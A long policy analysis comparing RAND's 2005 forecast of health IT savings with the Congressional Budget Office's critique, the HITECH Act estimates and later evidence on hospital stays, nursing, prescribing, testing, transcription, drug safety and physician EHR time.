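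RAND took the savings recent adopters had made on chart pulls and applied them to all doctors' offices, including small practices where one person handles charts, appointments and bills. If an EHR saves ten hours of a receptionist's forty-hour week, the practice still needs a receptionist. This objection is right, but it matters less than the one about hospital stays, because chart pulls accounted for only $1.7 billion of RAND's total.

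The objections also applied to a larger item, the $12.9 billion in savings forecast for drug use outside hospitals. That figure was based on three findings: one from a single clinic, an estimate for one vendor's prescribing software, and the opinion of an expert panel. The panel had estimated savings only for patients under capitation, where the doctor gains by choosing a cheaper drug, but RAND applied the result to fee-for-service patients too.

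Finally, RAND ignored the extra care people would use if lower costs eventually reduced prices and copayments. Hagen and Richmond thought total spending would probably still fall, but by less than RAND estimated. They did not quantify the difference.

They repeated Baker's objection to the other model, doubting that the administrative cost of a laboratory test could be as high as $40, let alone that interoperability could save $38 of it. The assumed $38 saving accounted for about $25 billion a year of the forecast savings. They also questioned whether doctors would skip 95 percent of avoidable tests. In a study at a Boston hospital network, doctors cancelled 69 percent of tests when a computer warned them that the test looked redundant, and a related study had found that about 9 percent of tests were redundant. Together, these figures imply about 6 percent fewer tests, less than half the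 13.7 percent reduction in Walker and colleagues' model. The model also assumed that only one prescription in 100,000 would still require a phone call between the pharmacist and the doctor.

Hagen and Richmond concluded that both studies appeared to significantly overstate what legislation would save. They thought the technology could make savings easier to achieve if payment also changed, but that buying more of it was generally not enough on its own.

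### RAND's reply

RAND responded with a letter from Hillestad and Robert Brook, the head of its health unit. Nextgov's *Feud erupts over forecasts of health IT's long-term costs* reports that they accused the budget office of errors of omission and interpretation, and stressed that the 2005 study was peer-reviewed and transparent. RAND's *Some Concerns About the CBO Study on Evidence of HIT Costs* gives the detailed arguments.

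RAND argued that its estimate was conservative because it had left out several benefits, including cheaper billing, research on large databases of patient records, better preventive care, and new ways of working like those that computers had made possible in other industries. It had also assumed a higher cost for hospital systems than some other studies had. Hillestad made much the same case to the Senate in July 2008. He described the estimates as neither best-case nor worst-case, and said that EHRs were "necessary but not sufficient" for better and cheaper care.

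The omitted benefits may well have been real, and billing in particular was a large cost. But adding them would not have corrected RAND's estimates of the benefits it included. If the savings on hospital stays were going to be $15 billion instead of $37 billion, possible savings on billing would not change that, and they needed their own evidence. The budget office also pointed out that the research benefits required someone to build the databases, pay for the studies and persuade doctors to change their practice.

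RAND's answer on the unfavourable studies was weaker. It said that it had left out "a few cases of negative effects", mostly errors caused by order entry systems, and that such systems would not spread. That does not explain why it also left out studies that found no effect. RAND said in a footnote that it had required multiple sources of evidence for every benefit it quantified, but three of the ten categories in its list of the main findings, including records in hospitals, had only one source.

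RAND said its baseline was not fixed at 2004, because the study modeled adoption as rising along a 15-year curve. That was true of adoption, but RAND still counted all savings above the 2004 level, including those that would have come without a new law. RAND accepted that the figures would change if adoption had already risen, and invited the budget office to update them using RAND's published model.

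Peter Orszag, director of the Congressional Budget Office, replied in a post on the office's blog, *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008): "Nothing in the RAND letter would cause us to modify our previous conclusions." His concerns were the question the study had asked and, "perhaps more importantly", how people had used the answer in the policy debate. He had no complaint about the peer review, the transparency or the corporate funding. He noted that RAND researchers had themselves compared a subsidy with continued adoption in another study, a comparison closer to what Congress needed.

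Hillestad gave the Senate an example of such a result. RAND estimated that if the government paid doctors an extra $1.50 per visit for using an EHR, for three years, the subsidy would cost about $2 billion and save about $16 billion over 15 years, or roughly $1 billion a year. The subsidy was small and for doctors only, so the estimate is a limited guide to what a larger programme would achieve, but it shows how far a policy's effect can be from a technology's total potential.

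### How a possible saving became a promise

Hillestad and colleagues wrote in the abstract of RAND's 2005 paper that the benefits were unlikely without related changes to the health care system. On one slide for a Washington briefing that month, Hillestad listed these changes and admitted that there was "very limited published evidence". But the opening slide omitted the changes and ended with "Government should act now".

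News coverage also tended to leave out the conditions. Nextgov described the $81 billion as net savings, although RAND had not subtracted the cost of the systems. Hagen and Richmond later made the same mistake. Headlines often used $162 billion, which included savings from better health. In Health Imaging's *RAND Study*, Hillestad called the potential savings "mind-boggling", though he added that they would not come overnight. He also published an article titled *Health Care IT Adoption Could Save USD162 Billion* (2006), two years before telling the Senate that his team had not estimated savings from healthier patients.

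Three Harvard professors advising Obama, David Cutler, David Blumenthal and Jeffrey Liebman, brought the estimate into the presidential campaign in a memo of May 2007. They forecast more than $200 billion a year in total savings, $77 billion of it from computerised records, and called RAND's estimate conservative. Harvard Magazine's *Obama's Harvard Health Plan* traces the campaign's promise of $2,500 per family to this memo. At a meeting in Virginia in June 2008, Obama said that his administration would cut a typical family's yearly premiums by as much as $2,500 "by the end of my first term", partly through paperless records.

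Henig and Robertson (2008), in *Obama's Inflated Health 'Savings'*, disputed the savings Obama had promised. RAND did not expect savings of $77 billion a year until 2019, after even a second term would have ended. Some of the savings would also come from EHRs that doctors were already buying, and John Shiels of the Lewin Group said that neither Obama nor Hillary Clinton, who had also cited RAND, could take credit for those.

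The $2,500 was a family's share of total savings, not a reduction in its premiums. Cutler explained that the campaign had divided total savings by the population and multiplied by four, for a family of four. Some of those savings would go to governments, employers and insurers, which might not pass them on. With about 300 million Americans, $2,500 per family requires some $188 billion a year, near the top of the campaign's range of $120 billion to $200 billion. RAND's $77 billion accounts for about $1,000 of the $2,500. Cutler argued that even if the $77 billion was too high, the total was still conservative because the campaign had left out other savings. RAND had also defended its estimate by pointing to savings it had left out.

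PolitiFact's *Savings projection is best case scenario* quotes a report that also estimated savings of about $2,500 per family but warned that there was "no consensus in the research community about how much each element will save". Healthcare Innovation's *Inside the Democrats HIT Savings Claims* quotes the Democratic platform, which promised savings of "up to $2,500 per year" and listed health information technology first among the sources of those savings.

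Support for EHRs crossed party lines and did not depend on a particular savings estimate. Mathews (2008) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that all three remaining presidential candidates backed the technology when the budget office published its critique. Senator Michael Enzi, a Republican who was sponsoring a bill to encourage it, said people could "squabble over the potential amount of savings" but that it would save lives and money. Orszag was more cautious, and KFF Health News' *CBO Director Orszag Says Health IT Holds Promise* quoted him as saying that it would not "magically bend the health care cost curve".

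### The official estimate for the HITECH Act

In January 2009 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the HITECH provisions would reduce total health spending by about 0.3 percent over 2011–2019, compared with RAND's 4 percent. It explained its reasoning in a letter to the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Congressional Budget Office, 2009). *Estimated Effect on Direct Spending and Revenues of Title IV* gives the figures for the law as enacted.

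| | RAND's estimate | Budget office's estimate for the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with an EHR | From 10–15% to 90% | 90% in 2019, instead of 65% without the Act |
| Hospitals with an EHR | From 20–25% to 90% | 70% in 2019, instead of 45% without the Act |
| Reduction in total health spending | About 4% a year by year 15 | 0.3% on average, 2011–2019 |
| Savings for Medicare | About $23 billion a year | $4.5 billion over 2011–2019 |

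Much of the gap comes from the baseline. The budget office credited the Act with raising adoption by 25 percentage points in each group, whereas RAND counted an increase of about 65 to 80 points. Scaling RAND's savings down to 25 points gives roughly $28 billion a year, or 1.4 percent of the $2 trillion the country was spending. The budget office's 0.3 percent would be $6 billion on the same base, so it seems to have expected each additional EHR to save about a fifth as much as RAND did. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the budget office did not publish it and the two definitions of an EHR differ somewhat. The budget office also expected the effect to fade, because it thought nearly all providers would have EHRs within 25 years even without the Act.

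Medicare's share of the savings is small because its fees do not fall when a doctor's office costs do, so it saves only when patients receive fewer services. The budget office expected state Medicaid programmes and private insurers to capture most of the savings on office costs by negotiating lower rates. It therefore projected that federal Medicaid spending would fall by $8.0 billion, more than Medicare spending would.

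The federal government would pay doctors and hospitals $32.7 billion by 2019, after subtracting penalties. It would save $13.2 billion on health benefits and collect $3.3 billion more in taxes, because employers would spend less on untaxed insurance premiums and more on wages. After some smaller items, the Act would add $17.6 billion to the deficit.

Supporters could quote the official figures selectively. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Federal stimulus bill contains comprehensive HIT act* (2009) said the budget office expected about 90 percent adoption "as a result of this legislation", although the office expected 65 percent of physicians to have an EHR without it. Jain and Blumenthal's *Congressional Intent for the HITECH Act* cited the office's projection that the Act would reduce federal and private spending on health services.

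*Obama's Digital Records Plan No Panacea* (Spak, 2009) reports that Obama returned to the larger number in early March 2009, about two weeks after signing the Act, when he said that electronic records would save some $80 billion a year. Hot Air's *Electronic records turn out to potentially add costs rather than reduce them* (2013) quotes a news report that said RAND's study had helped persuade Congress and the administration to spend the money. That is plausible, given how often politicians cited the study. But before Congress voted, the budget office had also estimated that the House version would add $15.5 billion to the deficit and cut health spending by 0.3 percent.

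## The predicted savings checked one by one

In 2019, the year for which RAND had forecast savings of $77 billion, the average American hospital stay was slightly longer than in 2005. California hospitals that installed EHRs used more nursing hours per patient instead of fewer. The forecasts were more accurate on some of the smaller items. Typing costs did fall, and RAND's figure for drug injuries in hospitals may have been roughly right.

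### Length of stay

RAND expected stays to become 15.2 percent shorter in each hospital that adopted an EHR, and these shorter stays accounted for $36.7 billion of the total savings it forecast. Between 20 and 25 percent of hospitals already had an EHR, and RAND expected 90 percent to have one by about 2019. By RAND's formula, the national average stay should then have fallen by about 10 percent, from 4.6 days to about 4.1. RAND did not publish this figure, but it can be checked against the actual average.

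The data come from the Healthcare Cost and Utilization Project (HCUP), a federal programme that collects hospital discharge records. HCUP's *Number of Inpatient Stays and Average Length of Stay, 1993-2006* shows that the average stay fell from 5.7 days in 1993 to 4.6 in 2000 and remained at 4.6 through 2006. *Overview of Hospital Stays in the United States, 2012* (Weiss and Elixhauser, 2014) reports an average stay of 4.5 days in 2012 and an average decline of 0.2 percent a year since 2003. The average stay in 2019 was 4.7 days (HCUP, 2021).

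American hospitals did shorten their stays by 19 percent, but in the 1990s, when few of them had an EHR. According to Hagen and Richmond, about 11 percent of hospitals had a fairly complete system in 2006, and Case Western Reserve University puts adoption at 80 percent by 2015. The two figures are based on different definitions, but adoption clearly rose a great deal while the average stay hardly changed.

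According to HCUP's notes on method, the sample has excluded long-term acute care hospitals since 2012. Patients in those hospitals typically stay for weeks, so leaving them out lowers the average stay in later years. This tilts the comparison slightly in the forecast's favour and cannot have hidden a fall in length of stay.

A change in which patients hospitals admit could affect the average length of stay. Hospital stays fell from 128 per 1,000 people in 2003 to 116 in 2012, and the patients whom hospitals stopped admitting were probably less sick. For example, if 100 patients stay an average of 4.6 days and ten of them stay only one day, treating those ten without admitting them raises the average to 5.0 days, even though the other 90 stay no longer than before.

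Something like this did happen. McDermott, Elixhauser and Sun (2017), in *Trends in Hospital Inpatient Stays in the United States, 2005-2014*, report that stays for unexplained chest pain fell from about 798,000 to 296,000, and stays for narrowed heart arteries from about 1,076,000 to 398,000. Stays billed as septicemia, a dangerous blood infection, rose from 518,000 to 1.5 million. The two heart-related declines alone explain little, since removing 1.2 million two-day stays would raise the national average stay by less than a tenth of a day. The growth in septicemia may have added more, but the combined effect is unknown, so we can't use the national trend to rule out that EHRs shortened the stay of a given patient.

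The savings are harder to find. McDermott and colleagues calculate that the average cost of a stay, adjusted for inflation, rose by 12.7 percent between 2005 and 2014, from $9,500 to $10,900. Sicker patients explain some of that increase too. RAND predicted $36.7 billion in savings from shorter stays and treated avoided admissions as a separate, more speculative benefit, so even if EHRs caused part of the decline in admissions, that would not count toward the $36.7 billion.

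### Hospitals with and without an EHR

Comparing hospitals that adopted an EHR with hospitals that did not is a better test, because both groups went through the same national changes. *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) made this comparison for 708 hospitals with at least 100 beds, of which 425 adopted a basic EHR between 2002 and 2005 and 283 did not. It covered Medicare patients aged 66 or older in the two years before and the two years after the year of adoption.

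The average stay fell from 5.58 to 5.49 days in the adopting hospitals and rose from 5.92 to 5.93 days in the others. After adjustment and rounding, the difference between the two changes is 0.11 day, or about two and a half hours. That is 2 percent of a stay, compared with 15.2 percent in RAND's model. RAND's numbers imply that each percentage point is worth $2.4 billion a year, so a 2 percent reduction would be worth almost $5 billion a year. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from practically zero to 0.22 day, and even a reduction of 0.22 day would be worth only about $9 billion a year, a quarter of the forecast.

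There are reasons to doubt even the 2 percent. When Lee and colleagues followed the adopting hospitals quarter by quarter, they found no change in the trend of length of stay. They also looked at surgical and medical patients separately. Surgical patients stayed 0.11 day less, which could easily be chance. Medical patients (those who did not have an operation) stayed 0.07 day longer, which probably was not chance. The effect for all patients should lie between those two numbers, so an overall fall of 0.11 day is hard to reconcile with them.

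The share of patients readmitted within 30 days also rose by 0.19 percentage points at the adopting hospitals relative to the others. If a second stay lasts as long as the first, these readmissions cancel about a tenth of the days saved. But deaths within 30 days fell by 0.18 percentage points, which matters more to patients than a stay two hours shorter, though it does not appear in a savings estimate.

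RAND's defenders can fairly object that two years is a short time for a hospital to learn a new system. The study also counted an EHR as "basic" if it had a computerised record, a central store of data and some decision support, even without order entry. Two of RAND's three findings on hospital stays came from order entry, so a fuller system might have done more.

Other researchers had mostly found no effect on length of stay. Lee and colleagues summarise a study by DesRoches and colleagues, who compared 2,953 hospitals at one point in time and found no relationship between having an EHR and length of stay. Amarasingham and colleagues studied 41 Texas hospitals and found fewer complications and lower costs where more of the work was automated, but no difference in length of stay. The lower costs favour the technology, but a comparison at one point in time cannot separate the effect of the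 software from the effect of good management, because well-managed hospitals may well buy more software.

The most favourable later result comes from researchers at Case Western Reserve University, who sorted hospitals into partial adoption, full adoption and "meaningful assimilation", meaning they had met the government's highest standard of use. Partial or full adoption did not shorten stays, but hospitals that met the highest standard had shorter stays without more readmissions. This fits RAND's condition that providers must use the systems effectively. Another possible explanation is that hospitals able to meet a demanding federal standard are also good at discharging patients on time.

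Hospitalists, doctors who work only in hospitals and take over the care of patients there, could also explain the shorter stays credited to EHRs. *The Combined Effect of the Electronic Health Record and Hospitalist Care* points out that hospitals took on hospitalists during the same years in which they installed EHRs. Hospitals hired them partly to speed up care, so a before-and-after comparison can easily attribute the hospitalists' effect to EHRs.

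If shorter stays had saved hospitals large amounts, their profits might have been higher. *Value of Electronic Health Records Measured Using Financial and Clinical Outcomes*, a more recent study, tested whether hospitals with more advanced EHRs had higher operating margins, taking length of stay into account. It found no statistically significant relationship, either in the same year or one or two years later. This is weak evidence, because margins also depend on prices and many other things.

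### Nursing time

RAND expected EHRs to reduce demand for hospital nurses by 11.4 percent, saving $12.7 billion a year. Furukawa, Santanam and Shao (2010) tested this prediction in *Electronic medical records, nurse staffing, and nurse-sensitive patient outcomes*, using the financial reports and discharge records of 326 California hospitals from 1998 to 2007. They compared each hospital with itself as it moved through the stages of EHR installation, so permanent differences between hospitals could not distort the result.

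Registered nurse hours per patient day rose by 15 to 26 percent at the second stage. The hourly cost of licensed vocational nurses, who have less training, fell by 2 to 4 percent, but the cost per discharge in general medical and surgical units was 6 to 10 percent higher in hospitals with an EHR. The researchers found no evidence that EHRs shortened stays or reduced the need for nurses. At the third stage, hospitals had 3 to 4 percent lower death rates for some conditions, but some complications became more common.

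A records system alone is unlikely to have raised the need for nursing by up to a quarter. California also began enforcing minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in 2004, in the middle of the study period, which forced the hospitals with the fewest nurses per patient to hire the most. If those hospitals were installing EHRs then, even an analysis that allows for a statewide rise in staffing would wrongly attribute some of the hiring to the software. The 15 to 26 percent estimate is therefore a poor measure of how EHRs affect staffing.

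This still counts against the forecast. For RAND to have been right, the ratios or something else would have had to offset a fall of 11 percent and produce a large increase as well. A minimum ratio would also have limited the savings more directly, because a hospital at the legal minimum cannot cut nurses however much time its software saves them.

More likely, nurses spent any time they saved on other work. A nurse who spends half an hour less on charting still works the same shift, so the hospital's wage bill would not change. Patients may have benefited from that other work, and the lower death rates could be a sign of it.

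In healthsystemCIO's *EMRs Have "Some Real Negatives"* (2010), Furukawa advised hospital managers and policymakers to expect smaller savings in the first years, because installing the systems might be harder than they had thought. Santanam added that most hospitals had fitted the systems into their existing processes and might need to re-examine those processes completely. The study ended in 2007, before the federal subsidies, so it covers hospitals that bought early and by choice. Later buyers had better software, but many bought it because Medicare was paying.

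### Prescription drugs

RAND's second-largest predicted saving was $12.9 billion a year from cheaper and fewer prescriptions outside hospitals. There is decent evidence for the part about cheaper prescriptions. *Effect of Electronic Prescribing With Formulary Decision Support on Medication Use and Cost* (Fischer, Vogeli and colleagues, 2008) studied Massachusetts doctors whose software showed which drugs an insurer preferred. The share of prescriptions for the cheapest group of drugs, mostly generics, rose by 3.3 percentage points more than it otherwise would have. The paper estimated potential savings of $845,000 a year per 100,000 patients.

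For 300 million Americans, that would be about $2.5 billion a year, a fifth of RAND's figure. But the doctors in the study still wrote many of their prescriptions on paper, and fuller use of the software would presumably have saved more. RAND's estimate of what the software could do in 2005 may not have been far off for this item.

Generics then rose from a little over half of American prescriptions in the mid-2000s to about nine in ten by 2019, largely because patents expired and insurers charged patients less for the generic version. An EHR prompt to choose the cheaper drug saves nothing if the doctor or pharmacist would have chosen it anyway. RAND's comparison, which assumes prescribing habits stayed as they were in 2004, would still count the savings from this switch to generics as a benefit of the EHR.

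RAND had forecast another $3.7 billion in savings on drugs used inside hospitals, based on the single trial at Wishard Memorial. None of the hospital comparisons above measured drug spending separately.

### Tests and scans

A doctor who can see last week's result should have less reason to order the test again. RAND expected savings of $3.6 billion a year from fewer scans and $5.2 billion from fewer laboratory tests, inside and outside hospitals. Himmelstein and Woolhandler, who had criticised RAND's paper in 2005, tested this idea with McCormick and Bor in *Giving Office-Based Physicians Electronic Access to Patients' Prior Imaging and Lab Results Did Not Deter Ordering of Tests* (2012). The study used a federal survey of 28,741 visits to 1,187 doctors in 2008.

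Doctors who could view earlier scans or reports on a computer ordered imaging in 18.0 percent of visits, compared with 12.9 percent for doctors who could not. After adjusting for differences between patients and practices, McCormick and colleagues found that doctors with access were still 40 to 70 percent more likely to order a scan. They found a similar pattern for blood tests, but having an EHR made no difference by itself.

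Farzad Mostashari, then the national coordinator for health information technology, objected that a survey of this kind cannot establish cause and effect. Doctors who order a lot of scans have the most reason to buy software for viewing them, so the causation could run the other way. The survey recorded whether a practice had electronic access, but not whether the doctor looked at an earlier result during the visit. It also could not distinguish a wasteful repeat from a scan that the patient needed. The survey dates from 2008, before the subsidies, when few systems warned doctors about duplicates.

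Given these objections, the study doesn't establish that computers make doctors order more scans. It is better evidence that computers don't greatly reduce scans. If electronic access by itself had cut imaging by RAND's 14 percent, the doctors with access must already have been much more inclined to order scans than the rest to end up 40 percent above them.

Exchanging records between organisations has done better. *Does Health Information Exchange Reduce Redundant Imaging?* (Lammers, Adler-Milstein and Kocher, 2014) looked at patients in California and Florida who had a scan in one emergency department and then went to an unaffiliated one within 30 days. It compared departments before and after they joined an exchange, using departments that did not join as a control. After a department joined, the likelihood of a repeat scan fell by 8.7 percentage points for CT, 9.1 for ultrasound and 13.0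 for chest x-rays. These are reductions of 44 to 67 percent from the sample's average rates.

That is good evidence of a real effect, though the departments chose whether to join and may have changed other things too. Exchange should help most in this situation, because the scan is recent and the second department would otherwise know nothing about it, but only a small part of American imaging takes place under those conditions. Estimating a national saving from these percentages requires knowing how many scans they apply to.

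Even here, many patients still had the second scan. An old result prevents a new order only if several conditions are met. The software has to find the right patient in another organisation's system. The doctor has to look, which takes time in a busy emergency department. The result has to be recent and good enough to answer today's question, and sometimes the doctor needs the image itself, not just the written report. The doctor also has to be willing to rely on it, even though a missed diagnosis could lead to a lawsuit and an extra scan may bring in a fee.

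Suppose the record is available for 80 percent of patients, the doctor opens it for half of those, and it makes a repeat test unnecessary in half of those cases. The exchange then prevents 20 percent of repeat tests. These numbers are invented, but they seem generous enough, and the result is still far below the 95 percent that the expert panel expected in Walker and colleagues' model. A warning that appears while the doctor is ordering the test removes one of the steps, because the doctor doesn't have to look for the earlier result. This is probably why doctors in the Boston study cancelled 69 percent of the tests that the computer flagged.

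Nationwide exchange of records also came late. TEFCA, the federal framework that links the separate exchange networks, began operating in December 2023, four years after RAND's forecast year. Counting the records sent through it will not show whether exchange saves money, because a hospital can receive a record that no doctor opens.

### Transcription and paper charts

Savings most plausibly occurred in transcription, where RAND forecast that doctors' offices would save $1.9 billion a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported about 105,000 medical transcriptionists for 2004 and about 57,000 for 2016. If each lost job had cost an employer $40,000 a year in pay and benefits, the total would be about $1.9 billion a year.

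The exact match is luck. The job figures include hospitals, but RAND's estimate did not. Some of the work went to typists abroad, which saves money but has little to do with EHRs. Speech recognition software took over some of the rest. A practice could use such software without an EHR, though it is more useful when the text goes straight into the record.

More importantly, doctors took over some of the typing themselves. A practice's accounts include a transcriptionist's wages but not the extra half hour a doctor spends typing in the evening. The fall in transcription jobs therefore saved money for whoever paid the transcriptionists, but it overstates how much labour was saved.

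Practices that have stopped using paper no longer pull charts. It is much less clear that this saved the predicted $1.7 billion, because a small practice still needs the person who used to fetch charts to answer the phone. In hospitals, RAND expected the cost of keeping records to fall by half, saving $2.5 billion a year. Employment of medical records technicians instead rose from about 159,000 in 2004 to about 215,000 in 2018. Many of them assign billing codes, so the increase does not mean that filing became more expensive. But because the workforce grew by a third, it is hard to believe that the cost of keeping records fell by half.

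### Medication safety

RAND's forecast of $1 billion a year from fewer adverse drug events in hospitals works out at about $5,000 for each event avoided.

Encinosa and Bae (2013), in *Will Meaningful Use Electronic Medical Records Reduce Hospital Costs?*, checked both parts of this in Florida's hospital records for 2010. They examined five functions required by the federal programme: order entry, checks for drug interactions and allergies, the ability to exchange key clinical data, a list of current medications and a list of allergies. About 10 percent of the hospitals had all five. A stay with a drug injury that began in the hospital cost $4,792 more than a comparable stay, which strongly supports RAND's value per event.

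The number of events is more doubtful. Encinosa and Bae estimated that the odds of a drug injury were 63 percent lower in hospitals with all five functions than in hospitals with none. After adjustment, the rate was 1.4 percent of stays instead of 3.6 percent. They projected that if every hospital in Florida adopted all five, the state would avoid 55,700 injuries and save $267 million a year, enough to pay for 22 percent of what the hospitals spent on information technology.

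This projection cannot be right, because it exceeds the number of injuries that occurred. Injuries of this kind occurred in 1.7 percent of about 2.5 million stays, or roughly 43,000 injuries. The calculation seems to have mistakenly applied the drop from 3.6 to 1.4 percent to every stay in the state, although most stays were in hospitals with rates nowhere near 3.6 percent.

A more cautious calculation assumes that the injury rate falls from the actual average of 1.7 percent to 1.36 percent, the unadjusted rate in the hospitals with all five functions. Florida would then avoid about 8,600 injuries and save about $41 million a year, enough to pay for about 3 percent of the technology. Applied to the 36.5 million hospital stays nationwide in 2012, the same reduction would prevent about 124,000 injuries and save $0.6 billion a year. That is less than RAND's $1 billion, but the gap is much smaller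 than in the estimates for hospital stays or nursing.

Even the smaller figure may be too high, because it attributes the whole difference between the hospitals to the software. Encinosa and Bae acknowledged that good hospitals might simply be the ones that adopt all five functions, and their results give some reason to suspect this. Hospitals with only one or two functions had 59 percent lower odds of an injury than hospitals with none, which was almost as good as the result for hospitals with all five. Hospitals with three or four did slightly worse than those with one or two. If the functions themselves prevented the injuries, we would expect hospitals with more of them to do better. On the other hand, even among hospitals with above-average death rates for heart patients, those with all five functions had 31 percent lower odds of an injury.

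The wider literature was also inconclusive. A 2011 federal review, which Encinosa and Bae cite, found 76 studies of medication software that measured what happened to patients. Only about a third of them found a significant benefit. Just five studies included a full economic analysis, and the review concluded that it was difficult to say whether the benefits were worth the cost.

RAND expected most of the safety savings, $3.5 billion a year, to come from patients treated in doctors' offices. That figure is harder to check, because someone who reacts badly to a pill at home may never appear in a hospital's records.

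### Predicted and observed

The table uses RAND's forecasts for when every provider has an EHR, with the safety savings added. "Comparison" means researchers compared providers with and without the technology. This is stronger evidence of cause than a trend but weaker than a randomised trial.

| Item | Predicted savings ($ billion a year) | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 36.7, from stays 15.2% shorter | National average 4.6 days in 2005 and 4.7 in 2019; 2% shorter in adopting hospitals, possibly no change | Trend and comparison |
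| Drug use outside hospitals | 12.9 | Somewhat more generic prescribing with the right software; most of the national shift had other causes | Comparison, for generics only |
| Nursing time | 12.7, from 11.4% less demand for nurses | More nursing hours in California hospitals, partly for other reasons | Comparison |
| Laboratory tests | 5.2 | No reduction among office doctors who could see earlier results | Weak comparison; missing for hospitals |
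| Drug injuries | 4.5, of which 1.0 in hospitals | Perhaps 0.6 in hospitals; unknown elsewhere | Weak comparison |
| Drug use in hospitals | 3.7 | Unknown | Missing beyond RAND's one trial |
| Scans outside hospitals | 3.6 | No reduction from access alone; far fewer repeats in emergency departments that joined an exchange | Weak comparison for access, stronger for exchange |
| Hospital records | 2.5, from costs 50% lower | About a third more records technicians, many of them coding bills | Trend |
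| Transcription | 1.9 | Nearly half of transcription jobs gone, with some of the work passing to doctors | Trend |
| Chart pulls | 1.7 | Task gone where paper has gone; effect on payrolls unknown | Missing for money saved |

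## The time physicians spend on documentation

When practices stopped paying typists, their doctors took over much of the typing. RAND counted the typists' wages as a saving, but assumed that office doctors would lose only 15 percent of their productivity, and only for three months. American physicians now spend nearly six hours in the EHR for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. Paper records took time too, so the technology added only part of those hours, but the value of the added time may well be enough to cancel the savings RAND expected on clerical work.

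### What researchers had already timed

Hillestad and colleagues counted the lost time as part of the cost of installation, along with the hardware. Researchers had been timing doctors and nurses at the computer since the 1980s, and a 2005 systematic review brought together 23 of their studies. The review probably came out too late for RAND to use, but the studies it covered were already in print.

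Computers cut nurses' documentation time by about 24 percent on average over a whole shift. But doctors needed about 8 percent more time per patient at a central workstation and 17.5 percent more at the bedside or in the examining room. In three studies, entering orders by computer instead of on paper increased the time doctors spent on orders by between 98 and 329 percent. These percentages are so large partly because writing an order on paper takes little time. In the study with the largest increase, orders went from 2.1 to 9.0 percent of working time, which is about 41 extra minutes in a ten-hour shift.

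One of the three was the Wishard Memorial trial that RAND relied on for its hospital estimates. Doctors in that trial spent 58.5 minutes per shift on orders with the computer, compared with 25.5 minutes on paper. RAND counted the trial's savings but included no continuing cost in its model for the extra 33 minutes.

The review also doesn't support the three-month limit. On average, studies from the first three months after installation found that computers added about 6 percent to documentation time per patient, while later studies found 66 percent. Studies that measured documentation time per shift found savings, but these were also smaller in the later studies, at 10 percent instead of 34. These averages make it hard to assume that the loss disappears, but they don't show that anyone got slower with practice, because they mix doctors with nurses and cover different systems, and a slow handheld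 device for home nurses raised the 66 percent figure.

Some practices did save time. *The impact of eHealth use on general practice workload*, a later review of general practice before the pandemic, classified 62 percent of the reported EHR effects as more work, 26 percent as less and 11 percent as no change. In one of the favourable studies, doctors reported saving 44 minutes a day after five months.

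### How the work reached the doctor

The clearest case is transcription. Suppose a doctor can dictate a note in two minutes, which a typist then types in eight, or type it herself in five. If the typist costs $15 an hour and the doctor's time is worth $80 an hour, having the doctor type the note saves the practice $2 in wages but takes $4 more of the doctor's time. In this invented example, RAND's method would count the $2 saving but not the $4 loss.

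With a template, a doctor clicks on "normal heart exam" and the software inserts a paragraph. The software can also copy the note from the last visit or pull in a page of test results, so a long note is nearly as quick to produce as a short one. In American notes, 77.5 percent of the text was automatic, compared with 60.8 percent in other countries, according to ACEP Now's *U.S. Clinicians Spend More Time with EHR Than Counterparts in Other Countries*. At those rates, a doctor who types 200 words produces a note of about 890 words in the United States and about 510 elsewhere.

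Another doctor often has to read the longer note. Arndt, Beasley and colleagues (2017) found in *Tethered to the EHR* that family doctors in Wisconsin spent 84 minutes a day writing documentation and 60 minutes reading notes. A template saves time mostly for the writer, and the extra reading offsets some of that saving.

The work of entering orders shifted to doctors in a similar way. A doctor with a paper chart could ask a nurse for a chest x-ray and leave the form to the nurse. With order entry, the doctor typically finds the x-ray in a list, attaches a diagnosis, answers any questions on the screen and signs. Order entry took the Wisconsin doctors 43 minutes a day. Many systems let other staff enter orders, but some organisations restrict who may do so.

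Alerts and reporting rules add smaller tasks. Arndt and colleagues mention "hard stops", screens that block a doctor until they complete a step, such as confirming that someone has checked a patient's medicines after a hospital stay. Quality programmes require data that a computer can count. A note that the patient gave up smoking in March is enough for the next doctor, but a programme may require the same fact in a separate field.

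Patient messages are the newest of these tasks and had no real equivalent on paper. Most record systems now have a portal, a website where patients can see their results and write to the doctor. In the Wisconsin organisation, portal contacts rose by 62 percent between 2013 and 2016, while office visits per patient stayed the same and phone calls rose by 3 percent. Most primary care doctors had no time set aside for these messages, so they answered them on top of a full day of appointments.

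The pandemic brought another jump. *More Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Micek and colleagues, 2024) followed 141 primary care doctors at the same organisation from 2019 to 2023. Requests for medical advice through the portal rose from 9.8 to 15.3 per eight hours of appointments, while phone calls fell from 26.2 to 23.5, so messages replaced some calls but added more work than they removed. *EHR workload surge persists post COVID-19* (epocrates, 2025), which summarises a study of 280,712 physicians, reports no such replacement nationally. Medical Economics (2024) also points to policies that let patients see test results before their doctor does. Patients who see an abnormal result may well write to the doctor before the doctor has read it.

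### Why the totals differ

Published estimates of EHR time run from an hour and a half a day to six hours, mostly because researchers count different things.

The best-known figure comes from a 2016 study in which Christine Sinsky and colleagues observed 57 physicians in four specialties. For every hour with patients, the physicians spent two hours on the EHR and other desk work. The figure is often repeated as two hours on the computer, and even the abstract of *Tethered to the EHR* leaves out the other desk work. In diaries, the physicians reported another one to two hours of work after the clinic closed.

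Arndt and colleagues used EHR logs, which record each time a user opens a screen or signs an order. Their 142 family doctors generated more than 118 million such events in three years. The researchers calculated that a full-time doctor spent 355 minutes per weekday in the EHR, 269 of them between 8 am and 6 pm and 86 outside those hours, including weekend work. Only 28 percent of the doctors saw patients full-time or close to it, so the researchers scaled up the minutes for the rest. The paper's 11.4-hour workday is also partly an assumption, because it counts all ten hours from 8 to 6 as work.

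A log doesn't record what the doctor does between two events, so researchers have to decide how long a pause can be and still count as work. Arndt and colleagues allowed 90 seconds. Epic Systems, which made the software these doctors used, stops counting after five seconds. If a doctor reads a specialist's letter for a minute without touching the mouse, the 90-second rule counts the whole minute and Epic's rule counts about five seconds. If the doctor spends that minute listening to the patient's lungs, the 90-second rule wrongly counts it as EHR time.

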